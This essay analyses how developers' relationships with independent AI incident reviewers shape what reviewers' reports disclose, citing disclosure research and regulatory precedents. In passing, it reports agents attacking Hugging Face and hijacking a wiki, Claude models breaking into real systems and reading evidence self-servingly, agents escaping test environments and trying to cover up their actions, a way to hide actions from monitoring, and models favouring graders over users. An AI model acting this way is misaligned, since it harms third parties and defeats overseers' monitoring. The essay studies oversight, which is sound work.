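The calculation assumes no false alarms, so a report of a serious problem is equally convincing from a frank reviewer and a timid one. Real reviewers make mistakes, but one worried about losing access has little reason to invent a problem. Readers can therefore largely trust the Hugging Face report's unfavourable findings about OpenAI's agents, but they should be more careful about concluding that something didn't happen because the report doesn't mention it.

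### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Relying on disclosure assumes that readers know how to use it and that it doesn't change the reviewer's behaviour. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people don't discount biased advice enough and that disclosure can make the advice more biased.

The experiment Cain describes involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and six jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Some students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and guessed its value. Others were advisers, who could examine the jar closely and send an estimator a suggestion. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy too, but paid the rest more if the estimator guessed too high. In half of these conflicted cases, a notice in large bold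 type below the suggestion disclosed how the adviser earned money.

On average, advisers without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. The advisers also privately recorded what they thought the jars were worth. They inflated their suggestions over these estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

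The estimators became somewhat more sceptical. The average gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew from $5.17 to $7.64, although that increase could be due to chance. But the extra scepticism didn't fully offset the $4 rise in the suggestions, and the estimators' average error grew from $5.14 to $6.69.

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and raised it to compensate, or they may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in later experiments, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

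The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth, and distrusting it could make them less accurate. A second experiment in Cain's thesis avoided much of this problem by using house prices. The 261 participants received detailed information about four houses in Pittsburgh, each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

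This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, by about $26,000 instead of $11,000. But disclosure also led the advisers to inflate their suggestions more, by about $52,000 over their private estimates instead of $31,000. Estimators who knew about the conflict earned 87 cents per house, compared with $1.37 for those who didn't, so disclosure cost them more than a third of their earnings. Learning the real prices of earlier houses didn't noticeably help.

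METR differs from these advisers in important ways. It publishes under its own name, and it cares more about its subject than most students care about a jar of coins. The students also knew about the disclosure before they gave their advice, whereas the investigators may have written footnote 5 after making many of the judgement calls it describes. But if such footnotes become routine, reviewers will know from the start that they can soften a finding and later admit that the relationship influenced them, which is closer to the students' situation.

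Reputation may not solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make a conflict worse, and may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. But AI reviewers compete at least partly for invitations from developers, rather than for clients who rely on their reports.

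### How readers respond

Telling readers which way a reviewer leans may not be enough. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes in his thesis, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some then read that the source wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that the number was random, or that the source might be trying to influence them one way or the other. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

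Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice even though they trust it less. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments showing that people can feel obliged to help an adviser once they know what the adviser stands to gain. A patient who learns that her doctor earns a fee for enrolling people in a trial may worry that refusing would look like an accusation. This pressure is weaker if someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict.

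Someone reading METR's report at home will hardly feel that pressure, but an official who works with METR every week might. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) explains that a disclosure can also increase trust because it suggests expertise. Either reader could take METR's close relationships with AI companies as proof of its expertise. METR may well have that expertise, but this doesn't make it impartial.

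The best evidence that disclosure can make readers more careful comes from research on doctors. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how doctors react to the source of a study's funding. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, 269 specialists in internal medicine each read summaries of three invented trials of invented drugs. The trials were of high, medium or low quality. Each summary named a large drug company as the funder, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

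When a trial named a company as its funder, the odds that the doctors would consider it rigorous were 37% lower than when it didn't mention funding. The odds were also 29% lower that they would have confidence in its results and 32% lower that they would be willing to prescribe the drug. MDedge reports that the doctors were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-quality trial than after a medium-quality one. The funder's name therefore affected prescribing almost as much as a drop from medium to low quality.

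The doctors were also about equally suspicious of good and bad company-funded trials. This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). The Incidental Economist partly defends the doctors because a company can hide data or leave unfavourable trials unpublished, and a doctor reading a summary can't check for either. It is therefore reasonable to trust company-funded trials somewhat less, but nobody knows how much less, and readers of footnote 5 have the same difficulty.

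Three of the nine researchers in that study disclosed that they had themselves received money from drug companies or the industry's trade association. The Incidental Economist's author said this didn't make him trust the study less. He may be right, but he couldn't know that from the disclosure alone.

Other doctors have reacted less to disclosure. A randomised trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had mixed results, and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce its bad effects. But they argue that disclosure tends to work best in experiments that make it unrealistically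 obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Those experiments are probably the wrong ones to rely on for METR, since nobody thinks it is lying on purpose.

Cain accepts that disclosure should help people who know how much to discount conflicted advice, such as institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies. For AI reviews, the equivalents are regulators, insurers and rival reviewers, who read many such reports and can compare them. Reviewers should write fuller disclosures mainly for these readers and include the missing facts wherever possible, because even an expert who gets only a warning has to guess.

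### A fuller disclosure

A reader of a clean report needs to know what the reviewers could examine, what they stood to lose by being frank, and how much they held back. To cover all of this, reviewers could disclose the following:

- **Terms of engagement:** the contract's clauses on scope, access, approval, redaction and ending the review early, quoted exactly where possible.
- **Money and credits:** the value of every fee, computing credit and free service, and any future work that the reviewer and the developer are already discussing.
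- **Changes that the developer requested:** how many there were, and how many corrected facts, protected secrets, or altered emphasis and tone.
- **Dropped claims:** how many findings from earlier drafts the reviewers removed or weakened, how serious they were, and whether new evidence or something else was the reason.
- **Refused questions:** each question, dataset or interview that the developer turned down, with its explanation.
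- **Dissent:** a short statement from any member of the team who thinks the report is too mild or too harsh.
- **A private log:** dated drafts and notes that an agreed third party can compare with the published report.

The Hugging Face investigators already disclosed much of this, including their terms and the value of their free computing. But they didn't say how often OpenAI's feedback changed the report's emphasis and tone, or whether the changes made it milder. Those details would have made footnote 5 far more useful.

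The log is the most important item, because reviewers are poor judges of their own bias. Before the developer saw a draft, the reviewers would give the third party a copy and a list of the most serious concerns they had found so far. After publication, the third party would compare these with the final report. It could then state publicly, for example, that of 60 changes, 35 corrected facts, 15 protected secrets and 10 softened a criticism without new evidence. The person who settles disputes over redactions could also act as the third party, since they would already have security clearance.

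With enough reviews, readers could begin to estimate the reporting rate. Suppose the logs showed that reviewers had published 90% of the serious concerns that held up. If reviewers also find 80% of all problems, they would report 72% of them, and the risk after a clean report in the earlier example would be about 11%. The logs would not show what share of problems reviewers find, so someone would have to estimate that separately, perhaps by hiding known flaws in a model.

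Reviewers could evade the log by writing less down, and a concern that a reviewer never let herself think through would not appear in it. Collecting the notes early and often would help, because reviewers would have less time to talk themselves out of a worry.

A review by Redwood Research shows that a reviewer can do something more useful with missing information than warn readers about it. OpenAI had discovered that the automatic graders used in training some models could see the models' chains of thought, which might teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out. OpenAI investigated, concluded that the mistake had probably done little damage, and showed Redwood a draft of its findings.

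In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. He said the most important fact missing from its account was the amount of computing used in the RL stage of training, which OpenAI had left out as commercially sensitive. He also said that OpenAI had revised its text to answer his most important questions after he criticised an earlier version.

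He then assessed the evidence in three ways. If readers assume that the missing facts support OpenAI, its account looks very reasonable. If they ignore every claim that OpenAI didn't back up, the account looks a bit worse. If they assume that OpenAI chose its facts to persuade them, the account isn't convincing at all. Readers can decide how much they trust OpenAI and see which conclusion follows.

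He was assessing what OpenAI had withheld, but reviewers could treat their own conflict the same way. They could explain what a reader should conclude if they had softened nothing, and what would change if they had softened every close call. Redwood had an interest in staying on good terms, since the review invited other AI companies to get in touch about similar reviews.

### Could more detail backfire?

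Developers might object that this much disclosure would make them regret inviting reviewers. If a company expects the number of its comments to be published, it may stop commenting or comment by phone instead of in writing. The Hugging Face investigators worried about discouraging invitations even without such a count.

This objection has little force against most of the list. OpenAI has already let reviewers describe their scope and terms, and disclosing a free computing allowance would embarrass almost no one. The objection is stronger against publishing dropped claims in full. Reviewers often drop a claim because it turns out to be wrong, and it would be unfair to publish a false accusation in a list of dropped claims. The public should therefore see only how many claims were dropped, how serious they were and why they were dropped, while the third party sees the claims themselves. A developer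 that mostly corrected facts would have some reason to welcome the count, because it would show that the developer hadn't tried to weaken the report.

The risk to candid reviewers worries me more as an objection than the risk to developers.

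## When does a developer invite investigators at all?

If a developer stops inviting reviewers after a harsh report, the reviewer can go on to other work, but the public loses future reviews. Wijk and colleagues let this worry influence how they drafted the Hugging Face report. If they were right to worry, a rule that made every report franker could also lead to fewer reports. How far a developer would go to avoid frank reviewers depends on what it would lose by inviting no reviewers at all.

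### Why silence should look suspicious

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why a seller who can prove the quality of its product will usually do so, even if the product is mediocre.

Suppose developers' safety records are spread evenly from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent), and any developer can prove its score by letting investigators in. If nobody did, outsiders would assume that each developer was average, at 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would then gain by inviting investigators. The rest would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would gain by doing the same. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to invite investigators. If AI developers were in this position, reviewers could insist on strict terms without risking their access, because outsiders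 would take a refusal as evidence of a poor safety record.

The argument assumes that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5, which the player could reveal or withhold, and asked another player to guess it. Players mostly withheld low numbers, but the guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high on average.

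The argument also depends on outsiders knowing that the firm has evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analyzed what happens when they aren't sure. An AI developer that has had no incident has no incident logs to show, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that is hiding a bad incident.

Keep the scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose outsiders think a developer holds evidence with probability *p*. A developer without evidence has to stay silent. A developer with evidence stays silent if its score is below some threshold *t*. The silent developers are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − *p* of all developers have no evidence, and their average score is 1/2. A share *pt* are hiding a low score, and their average is *t*/2. Outsiders who can't tell them apart will estimate a silent developer's score as

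[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A developer whose score is exactly *t* does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so *t* must equal this estimate. That gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (*p*) | It hides scores below (*t*) | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding something |
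|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | None stay silent |

When *p* is 0.5, many silent developers have no score to disclose, so a developer with a low score can stay silent without attracting much suspicion. When *p* is 0.9, most silent developers are withholding a low score. Outsiders therefore judge silence more harshly, and only developers with scores below 0.24 still prefer it.

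Mandatory incident reporting makes silence less useful to a developer because it raises *p*. Once a developer has had to report a serious incident, everyone knows that it has logs of what happened, and it can no longer pass for a company that had no incident. If it then turns investigators away, outsiders have good reason to suspect the worst. This works only if the duty covers the right incidents and developers expect to be caught if they fail to report. California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold.

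Food labels offer some evidence that compulsory disclosure reveals information that sellers would otherwise withhold. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory. The low-fat dressings already had labels, while many of the fattier ones didn't. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost market share.

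A developer may stay silent because disclosure has a cost, even if outsiders are certain that it has evidence. Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, added this cost to the model. If disclosing costs *c*, a developer with a score of *t* gets *t* − *c* by speaking and the silent group's average, *t*/2, by staying silent. These are equal at *t* = 2*c*, so with a cost of 0.1, every developer scoring below 0.2 stays silent. Strict terms could raise the cost by exposing more trade secrets or giving plaintiffs more material, which is the best theoretical reason to think that such terms would put some developers off.

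### A strict review, a lenient review or none

Besides choosing whether to invite investigators, a developer can look for more lenient ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has had an incident and is considering two offers. In the strict review, the reviewer sets the questions and publishes freely. This review would bring the developer 8 units of credibility, but with a 30% risk of a finding that loses it 40. The lenient review would bring 5 units, with a 30% risk of losing 10.

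| Choice | Credibility | Expected loss | Net result | Net result with a penalty of 6 for inviting nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 8 | 12 | −4 | −4 |
| Lenient review | 5 | 3 | +2 | +2 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

Without a penalty for inviting nobody, the developer prefers no review to a strict one, as the reviewers feared. A penalty of 6, perhaps from suspicious customers or a regulator, makes it prefer a strict review to none. But it still picks a lenient review, which avoids the penalty just as well.

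A legislature could rule out lenient reviews, or outsiders could treat them as no review at all. If outsiders only gave a lenient review no credit, its net result would be −3, still slightly better for the developer than the strict review's −4. Treating it as no review would add the penalty of 6, bringing the result to −9, and the developer would then choose the strict review.

The result depends on the 30% risk. If the risk of a bad finding is *r*, the strict review is worth 8 − 40*r* and the lenient one 5 − 10*r*, so the strict review is better whenever *r* is below 10%. A developer confident in its own conduct would therefore accept strict terms even without a penalty.

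A less confident developer can reduce the risk by narrowing the scope. If it steers a strict reviewer towards safer questions and cuts the risk to 5%, the review is worth 6, provided that outsiders don't notice and give less credit. Stricter publication terms might lead to narrower reviews rather than fewer reviews. In its November agreements, OpenAI accepted limits on its power to redact Apollo's findings but gave METR a smaller assignment than METR had proposed. This fits the pattern, but two agreements with different reviewers are only weak evidence of a trade-off.

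Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can respond faster after an incident if they and the developer have arranged access in advance. Agreeing in advance would also give the developer more reason to choose strict reviews. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious incident in the coming year. The risk of a damaging finding is then only 3%, so a standing agreement for strict reviews is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 to the developer, compared with 4.7 for a lenient one. This assumes that the developer gains the credibility as soon as it signs. After an incident, it would wish it had chosen differently, so the agreement would need a penalty for backing out.

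The remaining option is to reduce the damage from a bad finding. If the strict review's potential loss fell from 40 to 20, its value would rise to +2, the same as the lenient review's, and with any smaller loss the developer would prefer the strict review. Some of that loss is embarrassment, which no law can remove, but some comes from lawsuits.

### What lawyers advise companies not to write down

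Companies that have been hacked have faced this problem for years. They need experts to find out what went wrong, but customers who sue may get hold of whatever the experts write. US law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the investigators, hoping that one of these protections will cover the report.

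A court rejected that approach in a case against the bank Capital One. In 2019 a hacker obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same services, but under the lawyers' direction. When customers sued, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank in May 2020 to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order a month later. The bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons even if nobody had sued. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

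The ruling helped the customers, but it also made other companies more careful about what they let investigators write. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) drew on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers often restrict contact between the investigators and the company's staff, limit who can see the conclusions and discourage recommendations for better security. Lawyers also increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report.

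In Dye's terms, these lawyers lower the chance that the company holds evidence. A company that never receives a written explanation of its breach has none to hide, but it may also fail to learn how to prevent the next one. The interviews show what lawyers do and why, but not how many later breaches a full report would have prevented.

AI developers have the same reason to be cautious, and inviting METR makes the problem worse. A report for the public can't be confidential legal advice, and a company that shows its lawyers' analysis to outsiders may lose legal privilege over it. Anthropic's agreement with METR therefore keeps privileged information out of METR's reports, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This exception is normal but could grow. If lawyers ran the internal investigation of an incident from the first day, the company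 could claim that much of its best analysis was privileged.

The underlying facts would be harder to withhold. Privilege covers what a client and a lawyer tell each other, but showing a record to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged. An agent's transcript is an ordinary business record, so METR could still read it and reach its own conclusions. Reviewers who need raw logs are less vulnerable to this tactic than reviewers who rely on the developer's account of them.

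Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggest giving companies confidentiality for their incident investigations, whether or not a lawyer was involved, in exchange for disclosing specified evidence and analysis about the attack. An equivalent rule for AI could protect engineers' early guesses about the cause while requiring the company to give investigators the transcripts. This would remove one reason not to invite outsiders without letting the developer keep the incident to itself.

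### Reporting in exchange for protection

Aviation regulators have offered a similar trade since the 1970s. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

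The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting people to report their mistakes, and soon recognised that pilots would be more willing to confess to an organisation that couldn't suspend their licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976, removing names from the reports and publishing the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

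Pilots, controllers and others have sent in roughly two million reports. This is good evidence that protection makes people willing to talk, but the total doesn't show how many crashes the reports have prevented. It also can't measure how often a given problem occurs, because people choose whether to report.

The system also mainly protects individuals, whereas an AI developer is a company. The FAA's closest equivalent for companies lets an airline avoid a fine by promptly disclosing and correcting its own violation. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used it to disclose that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. An FAA supervisor then let the airline keep flying the aircraft uninspected. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later criticised the FAA office for growing too close to the airline, and Southwest agreed in 2009 to pay $7.5 million. Protection for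 companies that disclose violations can therefore become too lenient if the regulator also wants to keep those companies happy.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar policy, which economists and legal scholars have studied more closely. Since the mid-1990s it has waived the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violations, disclose them within 21 days and correct them, usually within 60. The company must disclose the violation before the government finds it. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

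Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Immunity therefore seems to work best when a company already fears that somebody will find out, because staying silent then risks penalties that disclosure could avoid. This fits the example of the three choices.

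In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. Regulators also inspected them less. These companies chose to take part, so they may already have meant to improve.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the violations companies disclosed tended to be minor, such as failures in reporting and record-keeping, compared with those the EPA found itself. AI developers offered the same terms might likewise report many trivial failures and few alarming ones.

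The FAA's and EPA's waivers both exclude the worst cases. Under similar rules, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because it harmed another company. Protected reporting is better suited to near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but did no damage. Developers have many incidents to learn from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 in METR's Frontier Risk Report, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover up what the agents had done. When an accident hurts someone else, the victims have a stronger claim to the truth, and a public investigator with legal powers makes more sense than a promise of leniency.

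### Who let investigators in during 2026

Developers handled four well-known sets of incidents in 2026 quite differently.

| Incident | Who outside the developer had evidence | What the developer did | Outside investigation by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | The victim | Disclosed the attack and invited METR and Redwood | Report published on 26 August |
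| Claude models broke into real systems during tests, in four incidents | Apparently few people | Searched its records, disclosed the incidents and engaged METR | Agreed, but METR had listed no report |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in a British government test | The government institute that ran the test | Published its own assessment | Independent report published in October |
| OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites | Reuters | Kept quiet until Reuters reported it | None reported |

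The OpenAI incidents fit Dye's model well. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked, so OpenAI could not easily have pretended it had nothing to explain. With the wiki, OpenAI apparently expected outsiders not to connect the activity to its agents. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that OpenAI chose not to disclose the hijacking until Reuters made it public. The attack on Hugging Face was also more serious, which alone could explain why OpenAI invited investigators in that case.

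In the British case, the developer didn't control the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. AISI had run the test and had the records, so Anthropic didn't get to decide whether to invite investigators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October together with an independent report published on AISI's website. But AISI had its own interest in how readers divided the blame, because it had deliberately given the model internet access.

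Anthropic's other incidents are harder to explain with Dye's model, because Anthropic seems to have found and disclosed them before anyone else could. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. OpenAI's disclosure may have led people to ask whether other developers had similar incidents, which would have raised *p* for all of them. Or Anthropic may simply have thought that the public ought to know. Outsiders can't tell from its conduct which explanation is right.

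On 9 September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate, and some of the terms were broader than those for the Hugging Face report. Anthropic agreed that METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that employees could share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasted eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented, though Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

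In August, before METR had published anything, Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR when it noticed that its earlier search had missed some. Among them it found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Preparing for outside investigators can uncover problems that a developer didn't know it had, which the developer might see as a reason to invite them or as a warning.

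Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited them. It attributed the change to a more complete analysis. Knowing that METR would read the same transcripts may also have made it more careful about making excuses, although nothing in the record proves this.

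Eight weeks from the announcement ended on 4 November, but METR's list of publications had no report on these incidents on 23 November. METR may have started later, extended the work or still been writing. The October agreement that gave METR employee-level access lets it publish on incidents without Anthropic's approval. If that right also covers the September investigation, METR's report will test Anthropic's tolerance much better than anything so far, because it will deal with harm that Anthropic's models did to other organisations.

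### What happened after critical reports

METR appears to have kept its invitations from Anthropic despite criticizing the company's work. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several of the company's supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in October, Anthropic gave METR's team employee-level access.

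OpenAI also kept inviting METR. During the Hugging Face investigation, it asked the team back twice after complaints about incomplete data. In November it named METR as an embedded assessor, although the August report had contained findings that must have been unwelcome. The monitoring pilot began on 21 July, before that report, so it doesn't count as a later invitation. The pilot's results were also unwelcome. CNA reported that the reviewers had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to bypass security restrictions.

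Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed that as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what their graders reward over what users ask for. Despite this finding, Apollo was able to announce a four-month pilot for six of its staff in November. However, the earlier work was joint research, and a company may accept unfavourable findings more easily in joint research than in a review of its conduct.

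Legal trouble didn't stop OpenAI from inviting investigators either. OpenAI announced the November agreements in the same week that California sued the company, according to ITPro, though it must have negotiated them earlier. The suit could still make OpenAI more cautious when the agreements come up for renewal.

These cases are evidence against the claim that one critical report is enough to end a relationship. They are much weaker evidence about more damaging reports, because METR has mostly disagreed with developers about evidence and emphasis while accepting their overall conclusions. Nobody has yet seen how a developer treats a reviewer who concludes that a model should not have been released. METR's November finding on Anthropic comes closest to testing this. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's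 public risk report understated how fast the company was speeding up. METR published this finding in the same month as Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Sam McCandlish responded that the work showed why evaluators are a good idea, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic's decision on whether to renew METR's access will be better evidence than his response.

There are also far too few cases to rule out a high risk that a critical report ends METR's relationship with a developer. On a generous count, METR published three critical reports in 2026 that were each followed by new work with the same developer: the March review at Anthropic, and the August and October reports at OpenAI. If each report had a 63% chance of ending the relationship, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none of the three did (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). To rule out even a 10% chance per report by the same standard,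 METR would need 29 critical reports in a row without losing an invitation.

The three cases aren't independent. OpenAI was already finalising contracts in October, so its November decision may have been a single response to both reports. All three cases involve METR, the best-known reviewer in the field, and dropping it in the autumn of 2026 would have made headlines. A smaller group might lose its access without anyone noticing. The reports may also have been milder than they could have been, as the Hugging Face investigators' footnote suggests, in which case the record partly shows what happens to reviewers who have already taken care not to offend.

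Developers also faced public and political pressure that autumn, which had the same effect as the penalty for silence in the example, so the same companies might choose differently in a year with less pressure.

Most seriously, the record leaves out developers that never invite investigators. The reviews of single developers that METR listed in 2026 all concerned Anthropic or OpenAI. If another company read the draft terms for an investigation and decided against it, the public wouldn't know. Reviewers could fill part of this gap by publishing every request they make to investigate a serious incident, with the terms they proposed and the developer's answer. Refusals would then appear in the record, and after some years outsiders could compare how often developers accepted strict and lenient terms.
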